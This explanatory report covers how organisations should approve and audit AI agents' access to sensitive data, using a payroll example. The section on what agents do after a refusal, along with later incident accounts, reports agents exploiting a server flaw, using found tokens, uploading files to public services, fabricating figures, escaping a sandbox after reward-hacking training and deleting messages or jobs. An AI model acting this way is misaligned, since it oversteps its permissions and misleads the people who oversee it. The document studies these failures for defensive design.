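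If nobody answers, the request stays pending and the agent gets no access. The agent also gets no access while the approval system is down. *Agentic Behavior Engineering* (Song, 2026) distinguishes a search that finds nothing from a search that fails. If the access check finds no approval, the agent should file a request. If the check can't reach the approval system, it should refuse for now and try again later, because a new request could mean asking the head of payroll for access that was already approved.

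### The permit and the check at the moment of use

An approval for two columns can become a much wider permission when the system turns it into database access. Zhou and Zhang give the example of a user who allows an agent to send one summary to Alice. The system records this correctly but then issues a general credential for sending mail. The mail service correctly accepts the credential, and the agent can now write to anyone. Let *P* be everything the approval allows and *E* everything the credentials and checks let the agent do in practice. The approval is enforced only if *E* ⊆ *P*, meaning that the agent can do nothing the approver didn't allow. If the head of payroll approves two columns but the database account can read the whole table, *E* includes the bank details and the condition fails. Payroll can fix this by restricting the account to a view with only the approved columns and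 offices, or by having the access check inspect each query.

The agent should never hold the database password. Yu and colleagues call the usual practice "authorization by exposure", because the agent gets the power to act by receiving a reusable secret. They cite an audit of 17,022 agent skills (packages of instructions and code that extend what an agent can do) that found exploitable, persistent credential leaks in 520, about 3%. In their design, SUDP, the custodian logs in, runs the approved query and returns only the result. Zhou and Zhang describe MiniScope as also keeping reusable credentials with an intermediary, but it limits access by session, whereas SUDP can limit it to a single operation.

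Hiding the password does not hide the salaries that the query returns. A result can also bring new access with it, which is the main subject of Zhu and Wang's paper. In one of their examples, an agent with permission to buy a read-only computing service also receives an administrator's credential from the provider, which gives it powers nobody approved. Their design quarantines each result until the system has worked out what the result allows the agent to do. If payroll's database returned a download link that works for anyone, the link would need a separate decision.

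The access check has to test the permit again at 10:15, because 75 minutes have passed since the approval. The head of payroll may have withdrawn the approval, or an engineer may have pointed the approved view at a different table. ZTAC, a system described in Zhou and Zhang's survey, guards against the swapped table by identifying the actual object before the decision and confirming at the moment of use that the operation reaches that object. Zhu and Wang's design rejects any target missing from a fixed list that records what kind of data each target holds.

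Zhu and Wang's design also accepts the operation and uses up the permit in one indivisible step. If these were separate steps, two sub-agents could both present the permit at 10:15 and pass before it was marked as used. In a test, the design accepted all 20 legitimate sequences of events and rejected all 40 unsafe ones. Because the sequences were prepared, the test shows that the rules work as intended but not how often a working agent would get stuck. The guarantees also assume that every protected access goes through the intermediary. If the pay agent can still use the analyst's old account, it can read payroll without a permit.

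A single-use permit causes trouble when a reply gets lost. Suppose the database answers at 10:15 but the connection drops before the salaries arrive. The permit has been used, but the agent doesn't have the data. Zhou and Zhang recommend giving each operation an identifier that stays the same across attempts, and checking with the service what happened to the original before trying again. They point out that an agent may react to a timeout by changing its plan, so that the new attempt no longer carries the old identifier. It would therefore be safer for the intermediary, rather than the agent, to retry the stored operation.

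These checks belong as close to the data as possible. Hossen (2026) tested browser agents in *The Agent Clicks Approve*, and a check at the service itself rejected all 70 requests that the user's task had not authorised and allowed every request that the task named. A builder shouldn't assume that an agent framework already does this. Mellafe Zuvic (2026) finds in *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* that common framework defaults still treat giving an agent a tool as authorising what the agent does with it.

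Yu and colleagues measured less than a millisecond of protocol overhead per call, so nearly all the delay in the payroll case comes from waiting for people.

The permit expires at 17:00, but an open database connection, a session token or a saved file of salaries may outlast it. *CreepScope* (2026) treats authorising each access and keeping privileges minimal over an agent's whole run as separate properties, and a system can achieve the first without the second. Zhu and Wang describe the same problem with purchases, where a refund returns the money but the credential it paid for keeps working. Similarly, closing the payroll request in the ticket system does not close anything in the database. The system needs a list of what it opened for this permit so that it can shut each item. Zhou and Zhang note that MiniScope cancels session tokens when the user withdraws the authorisation behind them.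 A file of salaries that the analyst is entitled to keep needs its own rule about storage and use.

### What agents do after a refusal

This process assumes that the agent files a request at 08:41 instead of looking for the salaries somewhere else. Anthropic's October 2026 post *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* describes agents that looked elsewhere. According to Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*, Anthropic calls most of the behaviour persistence, meaning that when Claude couldn't finish a task as given, it worked around a restriction instead of stopping. One model got an error from a university's public analysis tool, then exploited a flaw in the university's server to finish its calculations. In two other cases, models used access tokens from public websites to reach data that normally costs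 money. Several models used link shorteners to get round a length limit in Anthropic's own tools.

Anthropic said the real-world impact was minimal and that, to its knowledge, no customer data was involved (Ghaffary, *Anthropic's Claude AI carried out unintended actions on US govt websites*). The cases had different causes. One model had instructions to stop before submitting a form but submitted it because it expected another confirmation page. Giving it a way to ask for permission probably wouldn't have helped, since it didn't realise it was about to submit.

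A month and a half earlier, Anthropic had advised outside organisations that test its models to confirm that every challenge is solvable in principle. The company wrote that when a target is offline or a task is impossible, agents often look for other ways to complete it, which makes them more likely to act outside the intended scope. The advice was about cybersecurity tests, which reward persistence, but an agent that needs salary data and has no way to request it also has a task it can't complete within the rules.

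Mediafax's *OpenAI dezvăluie șase noi incidente de siguranță AI care au ridicat riscuri*, a Romanian news report, describes OpenAI agents that were building a spreadsheet together but couldn't open each other's files, so they uploaded the workbook to a public service for the others to download. OpenAI fixed a faulty file set-up that it said had contributed. In the same batch of incidents, however, an agent that already had the data it needed uploaded a file to a public service just to get a source it could cite. Another model tried to get revenue figures with a key it had found in a public code repository, and made the figures up when that failed.

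People do this too. In NordLayer's Confluence case, the API token was the employee's idea. TechRadar says the employee may only have wanted convenience. The article doesn't say whether the company had a way to request access, so an auditor couldn't tell whether the employee bypassed a request process or never had one.

It is therefore reasonable to believe that missing paths contribute to workarounds, but none of these cases measures how much. The spreadsheet incident is the best evidence, because the agents had a legitimate need and no working way to meet it. But they lacked working file sharing, and nobody tested whether they would have used a request form.

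Training is another possible explanation, and the evidence for it is stronger. Anthropic deliberately trained a model on 80 environments in which it could earn rewards by cheating. In cybersecurity simulations, the model then broke out of its sandbox and attacked other systems. The version from before that training misbehaved less in the same simulations. The obstacles hadn't changed, so the training must account for much of the difference. After the October findings, Anthropic began removing or fixing training environments that reward models for working around tool restrictions, according to The Tribune's *Anthropic restricts internet access in internal AI evaluations after Claude bypasses safeguards*.

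An experiment could separate the two causes. Researchers would give the same agent the same blocked task many times, with only a refusal in half the runs and a refusal plus a working way to request access in the other half. If the request option cut workarounds from 10% of runs to 5%, they would need about 430 runs of each version for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The rates might not carry over to real work. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* reports that models that often reason about being tested respected warnings more in real use than in comparable tests. However, it also reports that models that scored better on the tests tended to do better in real use.

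An organisation needn't wait for this experiment before it builds a request route, because without one even a perfectly obedient agent has to abandon any task that needs data it isn't approved to use.

### What the refusal should tell the agent

*KAIJU* (2026) argues for telling the agent as little as possible about why a check blocked its command. A model given the reason can rephrase the command, try another tool or test the limits of the rule. KAIJU's design therefore returns a generic error, which shows that a step failed but not why.

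The argument holds for rules that detect attacks, where an explanation helps the attacker. It works less well for payroll, because an agent that sees only "step failed" can't tell a refusal from a broken database, and an agent that thinks something is broken has good reason to look for a workaround. The model in the university case was responding to an error, not to a refusal.

A reply to a blocked query can explain how to request access without revealing how the check works, such as which wording triggers a block. For the pay agent it might read: "Individual salaries need approval from the head of payroll. File a request through the payroll form. You can read regional averages now. Do not look for salaries in other places." The last sentence follows Anthropic's advice to phrase limits as instructions. A claim such as "You have no access to salaries" can turn out to be false if the agent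 finds an old extract on a shared drive, and the agent then has to work out what the claim was meant to forbid.

Some agents obey notices that deny them access. *Will the Agent Recuse, and Will It Stop? (2026)* describes an experiment in which agents had to check the free disk space on a server. Their credentials worked, but the server displayed a notice denying access. Claude Code agents whose prompt said they were authorised still treated the notice as more authoritative and stopped. Another agent may ignore the notice, so the access check must keep blocking access. If an agent tries several other routes to the same data after a refusal, the system should pause the run and alert the person the agent works for.

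### When no path exists

Suppose the analyst next asks about people who left the company, and the agent finds a table of exit interviews. The table isn't in the inventory, so the access check refuses by default and can't direct the agent to a request form or an approver. The agent should be able to file a different kind of request to report that the table has no approval process and ask for one.

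The request contains the same eight fields and a copy of the refusal, and it goes to the resource's owner. If the inventory lists no owner, the request goes to whoever maintains the inventory, who must find one. Song calls this escalation, where the decision goes to an accountable human, and distinguishes it from clarification, where the agent asks its user what the task means. The pay agent should ask the analyst which leavers matter, but the analyst can't give it access to the exit interviews.

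The owner can decide this one case, adopt a rule for later cases, or refuse and suggest an alternative, such as a yearly summary of reasons for leaving. The agent has no access until the owner decides. If the owner doesn't respond by a deadline, such as one working day, the request passes to the owner's deputy. It should never be approved because time ran out.

These requests could become a nuisance. If 12 agents are refused access to the same table in a week, the owner should receive one request with 12 examples attached. A table's name can also reveal a secret, as "redundancies_march" does. When access to such a table is refused, the agent should get a reference number instead of the name, and only the owner should see which table it stands for.

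In the earlier audit example, where two tables had no approval path, this kind of request would have alerted each table's owner the first time the access check refused an agent. But the check never refuses an agent with standing access, so that agent's reads appear only in the logs.

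## Who should decide: rules, people or models

The head of payroll took 19 minutes to answer the pay agent's request, which is fine for one request. But if the company ran 40 agents and each made 50 requests a day for sensitive data, people would have 2,000 requests to review. At two minutes each, that would take about 67 hours, a full working day for more than eight people. If rules decided 90% of the requests, people would review the remaining 200, which would take just under 7 hours.

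The saving is probably smaller, because rules settle the easy requests and leave the harder ones for reviewers. If the remaining 200 take five minutes each, reviewers need almost 17 hours a day. Ten owners sharing the work would each spend 100 minutes a day on it, on top of their ordinary jobs.

Reviewers can also get through 2,000 requests by looking at each one less carefully. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people from outside the software industry supervised a simulated assistant through a day of e-mail and travel. Those who had to approve all 18 of its actions spent about eight seconds on each. At that speed, one person could clear 2,000 requests in under four and a half hours. Gekker and colleagues expect reviewers' attention to become the main limit on any approval system, and warn that people will bypass a system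 designed without regard for this limit.

*How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026) surveys 21 proposed systems and five commercial agents. It finds that the commercial agents tend to either ask users for permission constantly or let AI guardrails decide, and that users can't always control those guardrails.

### Written rules

With a written rule, the same request gets the same decision at any hour. The owner can also think the question through once, without an agent waiting.

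*Janus* (2026) describes a test in which a model approved loans. The model kept to the lending limit when its instructions included it. Without the limit in its instructions, it approved three loans beyond its mandate, and six once the researchers had fixed a missing unit in the amounts. Three of those six involved no malicious instructions. A fixed check outside the model blocked all six. In further tests, the researchers replaced the model with an approver that accepted every loan. The check blocked all 41 loans declared above the limit but allowed seven to be paid because their declarations understated the amount. A payroll rule has the same weakness if it relies on the agent's description of a query, so it should test the query itself.

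Rules also depend on people being willing to decide in advance. One group in Yan's experiment set rules of "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private information. They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, which left the decision for later, and they then decided badly. Seven of the 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for. The group with rules blocked 40% of these, compared with 60% for the group that reviewed each action individually. Users had approved 133 of the 148 excessive actions that went through under the rules at the time they came up.

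Data owners may commit more readily than members of the public did in an 11-minute study, because making these decisions is part of their job. But an owner who marks most paths in the table "ask" will get most of the 2,000 requests.

### The user and the owner

One reason to ask the user is that the user often knows things nobody else does. In *Janus* (unrelated to the other system of that name), Brigham, Bagdasarian and colleagues (2026) give the example of an e-mail asking an agent to forward the details of a family reunion. Only the user may know whether the sender is a relative. They tested six ways of involving the user, with simulated users, and found that user input could significantly strengthen privacy and security, though no design was best in every situation.

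At work, the user can judge whether an agent's request is part of the task. The user's approval can therefore narrow what the agent does, but it can't replace the data owner's approval.

Users also misjudge which actions a task requires. In the group asked to approve each action, people allowed 94% of the actions the task required and 40% of those it didn't. Twelve of the 34 let the assistant read their recent bank transactions, which nobody had asked it to do. No real account was at stake, so they may have been less careful than usual.

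The owner has the authority the user lacks, and often knows when a summary table would be enough. But owners are blamed for leaks and lose little when someone else's pay study is late, so they may refuse too many requests. A company can check for this by having the deputy decide a sample of refused requests again without seeing the first decision. Owners also need help focusing on what matters. Gekker and colleagues suggest showing a short summary with the details one step away, pointing out the riskiest part, and letting the reviewer check the summary against the raw data.

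### What a 93% approval rate shows

In May 2026, Anthropic published three figures about Claude Code that bear on how well users and models review an agent's actions.

| Figure | What Anthropic counted | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| About 93% | Permission prompts that users approved | How many they should have refused |
| 84% fewer | Prompts after Anthropic confined the agent to a sandbox, which limits where it can write and blocks the network by default | Whether users judged the remaining prompts better |
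| About 83% | Overeager actions that "auto mode", in which a model does the reviewing, caught before they ran | How well it would judge requests to read sensitive data |

Claude Code launched with reads allowed, so the 93% approval rate mostly covers writing files, running commands and using the network. Anthropic reports that users pay less attention to each prompt the more prompts they see, and that this "approval fatigue" appeared within weeks. Approval fatigue is plausible, but the approval rate doesn't prove it.

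Let *b* be the share of requests that ought to be refused, *g* the share of good requests that the reviewer approves, and *m* the share of bad requests that the reviewer approves by mistake. Then

approval rate = (1 − *b*) × *g* + *b* × *m*

If 7% of requests are bad, a perfect reviewer approves 93% of them all, and so does someone who approves 93% at random. The overall approval rate is therefore a poor measure of how well someone reviews, as Yan's results also show. With *g* at 94%, *m* at 40% and 7 bad actions out of 18, people who decided every action approved about 73% overall. Had only 1% of the actions been bad, the same behavior would have produced an approval rate of about 94%, close to Anthropic's figure, although these people would still have approved two in five bad actions.

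To find *m*, the company has to know which requests are bad, and the simplest way to know is to plant some. The head of payroll and the security team write requests that should be refused, such as one for bank details to support a pay-gap study. The approval system mixes these with real requests, and the access check blocks the planted ones even if a reviewer approves them. Reviewers should know that the company does this, but not which requests are planted.

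If a team of reviewers approves none of 60 planted bad requests, its true rate of wrong approvals is probably below 5%. If it approves six, the estimate is 10%, with a plausible range of roughly 5% to 20%. Comparing the rates on quiet and busy days, or for the first and last decisions of the day, would test for fatigue. Only about one request in 200 should be planted, because reviewers who see a bad request every few minutes may stay more alert than they would in their normal work.

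Cutting the number of prompts doesn't guarantee better decisions either. In Yan's experiment, people whose own rules left them about 11 prompts to review approved 67% of the bad actions they saw, compared with 40% among those who reviewed all 18. The two groups saw different selections of actions, and 18 prompts may be too few to tire anyone. But the result is a reason not to assume that an 84% drop in prompts makes people more attentive.

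Some users may also have changed how they supervise. Anthropic found that experienced users use automatic approval about twice as often as new ones but interrupt the agent more often. Software practitioners interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) watched an agent more or less closely depending on the risk of the task, their trust in the agent, and their own time and fatigue. Interrupting an agent partway through a code change can still save the change, but once the agent has read sensitive data, such as a payroll table, interrupting it is too late to prevent the access.

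### A model as the decider

A model can review every request and doesn't get tired. Anthropic has gone furthest with model review. In August, it made this the default on several plans, according to its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*. *Anthropic Unveils 'Auto Mode' for Claude Code*, a newsletter article, explains that the reviewing model doesn't see the results of the agent's tool calls, so instructions hidden in a file can't sway it. After the model blocks three requests in a row, or 20 in total, the system passes the decision to a person.

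The 83% comes from only 52 real examples of overeager actions, according to gu-log (2026), a blog that summarises Anthropic's evaluation. The full system missed 17% of them, or about nine, and with so few examples the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. The system also wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary tool calls and missed 5.7% of 1,000 invented attempts to send data out. Its first stage alone missed only 6.6% of overeager actions but wrongly blocked 8.5% of ordinary calls. The owner of a payroll table might reasonably accept more interruptions than Anthropic did in order to miss fewer overeager actions.

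At those rates, the company would stop about 17 of the 20 bad requests among its 2,000 each day (1%) and let about 3 through. It would also block about 8 good requests. For payroll data, the missed requests could mean three disclosures of salaries a day.

Auto mode may also check for the wrong kinds of action. Anthropic designed it to catch actions that are irreversible, destructive or directed outside the user's environment. If an administrator has defined the company's databases as part of that environment, reading payroll data might not fit any of these categories.

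Models can review actions well when they are told what the task is. In another part of Yan's experiment, a model reviewed the 18 actions first. It passed 8, all of them required, and referred 10 to the user, including all 7 that went beyond the task. The users then approved those 7 actions 46% of the time, even though the model had flagged them. This was one prepared set of decisions, so it is weak evidence of the model's general accuracy. But it suggests that when a model flags a request for sensitive data, the request should go to the data's owner rather than to the user, who wants the task finished.

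Another approach is to predict what a particular person would decide. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, asked 205 people which personal data an assistant could share with various tools. Their system predicted each person's decisions from that person's earlier answers and those of similar people, and it was correct 85.1% of the time. It granted 15.2% of the requests that people had refused and refused 14.8% of those they had allowed. When it decided only the requests it was most confident about, accuracy rose to 94.4%, but a person had to decide the remaining 74%.

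With no history for a person, accuracy was 66.9%. People had allowed 69% of the requests in the data, so a system that approved every request would have scored slightly higher, but it would also have approved the ones people wanted refused. With one to four earlier questions from the same person, accuracy rose to 77.7%.

Predictions of what people would approve are least reliable for the data where approval matters most. People disagreed most about account credentials and employment details, with answers split almost evenly, and least about music history. A system that learns from past approvals can also learn from careless ones. If the head of payroll spends a month approving requests without reading them, the system will predict approval for similar requests.

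Zhou and Zhang describe a system built by Brigham and colleagues that combines these approaches. It applies standing rules first and passes anything they don't approve to an assistant that can consult the user. I would be uncomfortable letting the assistant grant access to sensitive company data.

It is safer for the model to refuse requests or pass them on, and for a rule or a person to grant them, because a wrong grant discloses the data, while a wrong refusal goes to the owner and causes some delay. An owner can still adopt a rule that lets a model decide some class of requests, but is then responsible for the model's mistakes.

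### Two approvers

Requiring two approvals prevents one careless, deceived or dishonest person from releasing the data alone. The second approver adds less protection the more often the two make the same mistakes.

Suppose two approvers each wrongly approve 10% of bad requests. If their mistakes are independent, both approve 0.1 × 0.1 = 1% of them. *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (Li and Hai, 2026) treats each judgement as partly shared and partly individual. Let *W* be the shared part, and *q*(*W*) the chance that one approver accepts a bad request given *W*. The chance that both accept it is the average of *q*(*W*)². An average of squares is never smaller than the square of the average, so the result can't fall below 1%, and it rises as more of the judgement is shared. With a correlation of 0.6 between the underlying judgements, both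 approve about 3.9% of bad requests. With a correlation of 1, both approve 10%, the same as one approver alone.

Li and Hai measured these correlations in 28 models that approved or rejected factual claims, mathematical solutions, computer code and answers to questions. Openly available models from different families had an average correlation of about 0.6. When the same model judged the same case again, the median correlation was 1.00. None of the tests involved access requests, but the results support Gekker and colleagues' argument against relying on agents to review each other. Gekker and colleagues argue that two-party approval works because the reviewers know different things and make largely unrelated mistakes. Agents trained on similar data tend to share blind spots, and the same malicious input may fool both. They prefer human review, limits enforced by hardware, or formal verification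 (mathematical proof that a system keeps to its limits).

An agent should never approve its own request, and neither should its sub-agents or another copy of the same model. Having a different company's model approve requests may not help much. After allowing for capability and type of task, Li and Hai found no clear link between models being from the same family and making the same mistakes on bad cases.

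People can make the same mistakes too, especially if the second approver sees that the first has already said yes. For bank details, the head of payroll and the finance director should each see the full operation and decide before learning the other's answer. But requiring both approvals will block up to 10% of good requests if each person wrongly refuses 5% of them.

### Letting containment carry the weight

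Anthropic draws a different lesson from its figures and recommends limiting what an agent can reach before trying to influence or supervise what it does. In the first version of Claude Cowork, the agent ran inside a virtual machine, and nothing outside it could grant an exception. In Claude Code, a process outside the sandbox determines whether each command has to run inside it, so a persuasive malicious prompt or a tired user's click can let a command run outside the sandbox. Anthropic recommends a fixed boundary wherever the typical user lacks the expertise to judge an exception.

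The argument for containment is strong for requests that nobody should have to review. If the pay agent can reach only regional averages, no one needs to review its attempts to read bank details. If containment cut the company's requests by the same proportion as the sandbox cut Claude Code's prompts, 2,000 requests would fall to 320, which would take about 11 hours to review at two minutes each.

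But whoever sets the boundary can't foresee every task. The analyst's question about high earners was legitimate and needed salaries that lay outside the boundary. Without exceptions, the agent would have no approved way to get them. The company can keep the boundary fixed for the agent and its user while letting the data's owner open it for one stated operation, as the head of payroll did. Containment then handles most accesses, and the owner reviews the few requests whose approval depends on their purpose.

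### Emergency access

Sometimes waiting for the owner's approval does more harm than the access would. Gekker and colleagues suggest letting agents take tentative steps before approval and undoing them if the answer is no. That could work for file edits but not for reads, which can't be undone, so access to sensitive data before approval needs a separate route with stricter conditions.

Suppose the file that pays the company's 4,200 employees fails at 21:00 on the night before payday. The bank will accept corrections until 23:00, and neither the head of payroll nor the deputy answers the phone. A payroll engineer needs the bank details for 60 rejected payments. This is a good case for emergency access, because the deadline is real, the harm is serious and the engineer has tried the normal route. A pay study due in the morning would not qualify.

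The engineer records the incident number, what will happen if the company waits, whom they tried to reach and which records they need. Writing only "urgent" isn't enough, because a later reviewer couldn't check it. The system opens those 60 records for one hour and immediately alerts the head of payroll, the deputy, the finance director and the security team. Access then ends automatically, and the engineer must give a new reason to extend it.

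On the next working day, someone who took no part in the access compares the log with the stated reason. The reviewer checks whether the emergency was real, whether the engineer read only what was needed, and whether the company could have foreseen the problem. If the same file fails every month, payroll needs an ordinary approval path for correcting it. Without that step, people start using the emergency route for routine work, as has happened in hospitals. If nobody completes the review by the deadline, the case should go to the security team's manager. The log should keep the access marked as an emergency so that nobody mistakes it for one approved in the ordinary way.

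Agents should not be able to invoke this route for sensitive data. An agent that has just been refused access is a poor judge of whether its task is an emergency, and an attacker could invent an emergency in a document the agent reads. The later review also deters people because they can lose their jobs, but it can't deter an agent in that way. At one query a second, an agent could make 3,600 queries before the hour ran out. Malik and colleagues apply the same restriction to network devices. Human operators can connect directly only through an emergency route, and agents can't connect directly at all.

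Waiting for a person to decide causes delays when no one is awake. An agent can reduce the delay by calling the person on duty and preparing the request, so that the person only has to check it and decide. For emergencies the owner can foresee, a rule written in advance is better. Payroll could let a fixed, reviewed procedure resend rejected payments whenever the bank's system reports a failure, without showing the agent any account numbers.

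## What the logs must record

Reviewing an emergency access takes a record of the stated reason and of what the engineer read, and ordinary accesses need the same. An audit draws on four kinds of record:

- the request, which sets out what the agent asked for
- the decision, which gives the answer and who or what gave it
- the permit, which sets out what the system then allowed
- the access, which sets out what the agent did.

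A database's log normally holds only the accesses. ISO's draft standard *Health informatics — Audit trails for electronic health records* (2026) also covers only accesses and queries, but notes that judging whether an organisation followed its own policy can require further data, such as permission tables. For agents, the other three records provide that data.

### One example of each record

These examples come from the payroll case, set here on Monday 30 November 2026. The pay agent read the North salaries itself and had a sub-agent read the South salaries. The last column records the South read.

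| Field | Request | Decision | Permit | Access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identifier | RQ-7041 | DE-5520 | PM-3307 | AC-90218 |
| Points back to | AC-90105 (the refused query) | RQ-7041 | DE-5520 | PM-3307 |
| Task run | RUN-318 | RUN-318 | RUN-318 | RUN-318 |
| Time (UTC) | 08:41:07 | 09:00:22 | 09:00:23 | 10:40:15 |
| Written by | Approval system | Approval system | Permit issuer | Payroll database |
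| Who acted | Pay agent | Head of payroll | Permit issuer | Query sub-agent |
| Parent agent | None | None | None | Pay agent |
| Person represented | Analyst | Analyst | Analyst | Analyst |
| Resource | payroll/prod/salaries | payroll/prod/salaries | payroll/prod/salaries | payroll/prod/salaries |
| Scope | Salary and region; North and South | As requested | As requested | Salary and region; South; 1,020 rows |
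| Operation | One read per office | Approved, including sub-agents | One read per office, until 17:00 | Read, succeeded |
| Recipient | Analyst | Analyst | Analyst | Query sub-agent's session |
| Purpose | Explain pay gap | Explain pay gap | See DE-5520 | See DE-5520 |
| Rule version | Payroll rules 14 | Payroll rules 14 | Payroll rules 14 | Payroll rules 14 |

The second row lets an auditor match an access to its approval by following identifiers, from AC-90218 back to RQ-7041, instead of guessing from names and times. The refused query at 08:40 also has an access record. The access check wrote that record because the query never reached the database.

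Approval and access records must use a single canonical name for each resource. The database team may call the payroll table `hr_prod.emp_comp`, while the finance team's reporting tool lists it as "Payroll" and last night's backup has a third name. If the approval is recorded under one name and the access under another, an approved read looks unapproved. The systems that write the records therefore have to translate every other name into the canonical one.

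The logs must record the rule version because rules change. Suppose that on 1 December the head of payroll adopts version 15, which also requires the finance director's approval for individual salaries. An auditor who tested Monday's read against version 15 would wrongly call it unapproved. When access is decided by rule, as it is for the nightly report agent, the head of payroll creates one decision record on adopting the rule, and each night's permit refers to that record.

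All of these systems also need synchronised clocks. If the database's clock runs ten minutes slow, a read at 17:06 goes into the log as 16:56 and appears to fall within the permit. Each service should set its clock from the same source and record how far the clock had drifted.

For health records, ISO's draft calls for every access record to show when the access happened, who made it and whose data it concerned. It treats the query as a separate event, with its own record of the search conditions. That distinction is useful for payroll as well. If an agent searches for anyone in the South office who earns over £150,000 and gets no results, the empty result still reveals something about pay in that office, even though no salary has left the database.

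### Carrying the identifiers from agent to agent

The query sub-agent's record is useful only if an auditor can trace it back to the analyst. The sub-agent might exist for four minutes, and a month later the auditor could learn nothing from its name alone.

The software that runs the agents should pass the identifiers along, because a model that has to copy them into its messages can omit one or copy the wrong one from a document. When the analyst starts the task, the software creates RUN-318 and issues a signed token that identifies the run, the analyst and the pay agent. When the pay agent starts a sub-agent, the software issues a second token that identifies the same run and analyst, the sub-agent, and the pay agent as the sub-agent's parent. This token grants no more authority than the pay agent had. The database checks the signature and copies the token's fields into its access record.

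Queued jobs need the same link. Each job should carry the run identifier, and the software should issue a fresh token when the job resumes, so no credential has to stay valid overnight. A retry keeps its original identifier, so the auditor can count two attempts at one read as one operation.

Some handovers have no token, such as when one agent leaves a task for another in a shared spreadsheet. The second agent should then start a new run and make its own request. If it just copies "PM-3307" from the spreadsheet, the access check should deny the request.

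### Who writes the access record

The payroll database should write the access record, since it has both the query it ran and the rows it returned. An agent may leave a read out of its report or describe it wrongly. The software around the agent is more reliable, but it records only the calls that pass through it, so it would miss reads made through the analyst's old account, which connects directly to the database.

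A service can't identify the agent without help. To Anthropic's servers, a request from Claude Cowork looks the same as one from any other program. Only the virtual machine in which the agent works can establish where the request came from. The token has to carry that information to the service, which then records it with the action the service took.

Even an accurate record can fail to reveal misuse. Anthropic warns that when hidden instructions steer an agent into sending data out, the log shows only a successful, authorised call. In the payroll case, the database would record a permitted read by the sub-agent. If the sub-agent then e-mailed the salaries to a consultant, the mail service's log would show it, and the shared run identifier would link that entry to the database read.

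### Why an agent's notes are not an approval

Agents that work on a task for days or weeks keep notes, usually called memory, because a model can take in only a limited amount of text at once. Those notes often include instructions about what the agent may and may not do, but those instructions can be lost. In February 2026, an e-mail agent's software condensed its notes and dropped the owner's instruction to confirm before acting. The agent then deleted more than 200 messages that it was only supposed to review.

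Cerruti, Okamoto and Erol (2026), in *Agent Memory Is a Surface for Endogenous Authorization Laundering*, measured how often notes go wrong without an attacker. One model read an invented organisation's history and kept notes on it. A second model saw only those notes and a new request, then decided whether to act. A ledger derived from the history, which neither model could see, recorded what the organisation had actually authorised. The researchers tested seven models as note-takers and two as actors, on purchasing, cybersecurity and finance tasks.

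In one case, an approver lets a buyer order lunches and coffee from a supplier for up to $6,000, and later narrows this to lunches only. A purchasing system then lists the supplier under "lunches and reception refreshments". The note-taker adds this category to the permission, although the label grants no permission, and the second model orders $6,000 of refreshments.

When note-takers updated structured notes a piece at a time, they recorded a false permission for up to 45.4% of the unauthorised requests. The second model acted on a false permission in 99.0% of trials. After the researchers corrected the notes, it did so in 1 of 390. Both acting models had made no errors when given correct notes, so the problem was mostly the false permissions in the notes.

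The researchers then tested what happens when an agent's own log feeds into its notes. After each request, they added a line to the history stating the agent's decision and had the note-taker update its notes before the next request. A control group received the same number of empty updates. Over three rounds, the note-takers created 171 permission records that cited only the agent's own log lines, compared with 4 in the control. In nearly all the failures that came from these log lines, the note-taker had mistaken an escalation, a refusal or an order for a grant of permission.

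Those 171 records raised the rate of unauthorised actions by only a little under three percentage points. They had a larger effect on permitted work. By the third round, the share of legitimate requests the agents carried out was 14.3 percentage points lower than in the control. The cases were synthetic, and none of the models that took the notes came from Anthropic, OpenAI or Google, whose strongest models may keep better notes.

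The finding still matters for an audit. On Tuesday the pay agent's notes might contain "Read North salaries on Monday, no problems." The agent might take this as permission and try to read the salaries again after the permit has expired. An auditor might take it as proof of approval, which would mean treating the access itself as evidence that it was approved. Both should look for the decision record instead.

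Filtering the agent's notes is a poor substitute for looking up the approval decision. Cerruti and colleagues kept only permissions whose cited sources all came from people with the authority to grant them. This cut unauthorised actions from 23.5% to 7.3%, but it also cut legitimate actions from 93.1% to 53.2%, partly because the filter deleted valid permissions that also cited a colleague without that authority. The notes are still worth keeping because they may show what the agent was trying to do.

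### How logs fail

In November 2025, OpenAI split one large service into several smaller ones and left out a setting that one of them needed to publish audit events for its API platform. Events from that service disappeared, while other logging continued. A separate fault had disrupted the monitoring that might have caught this, and OpenAI had no alert for a drop in the number of events. It learned of the problem from customers on 19 February 2026, about three months later, and fixed it in a little over two hours.

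Recovering the records was harder. The loss affected 18 types of event, including the creation and deletion of API keys, users and projects. OpenAI could rebuild many of the events from other data, but not the field showing who had acted and from which session or network address. For six types of update, it could recover only the latest change to each item. A customer investigating a suspicious key from that period might be unable to find out who created it. OpenAI advised customers to consult their own identity and change-management logs, if they had kept them.

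Isolating an agent can also hide its activity. Companies often install security software on employees' computers to monitor what programs do. When Claude Cowork ran in its virtual machine, this software could detect only a single process, not the activity inside it. Anthropic's partial remedy was to let administrators export event logs afterwards, which it concedes is not the same as live monitoring. A payroll database on the company's network would still record the agent's reads. When the agent reads files in a folder the user has opened to it, there may be no service recording those reads, and the exported logs may be the best record available.

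Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) describes a case in which the record was missing. Anthropic uses automated systems to review records of its staff's AI use after the fact, people to examine what those systems flag, and separate controls to block some actions outright. According to a security blogger's summary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), one employee's AI use was neither logged nor covered by the automated review. The employee gave an agent an open-ended task on a computing cluster that held very sensitive resources. Because of old instructions that were still in place, the agent started sub-agents with their permission checks switched off. Nobody was monitoring the sub-agents either, and one of them deleted a large number of jobs.

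The deletion led people to notice the agents and shut them down. Anthropic believes the sub-agent meant to delete only its own jobs, but it has no monitoring record to confirm this. A log written by the cluster could show which jobs the sub-agent named, but Anthropic would also have needed a record of the agent's work to learn why it chose them.

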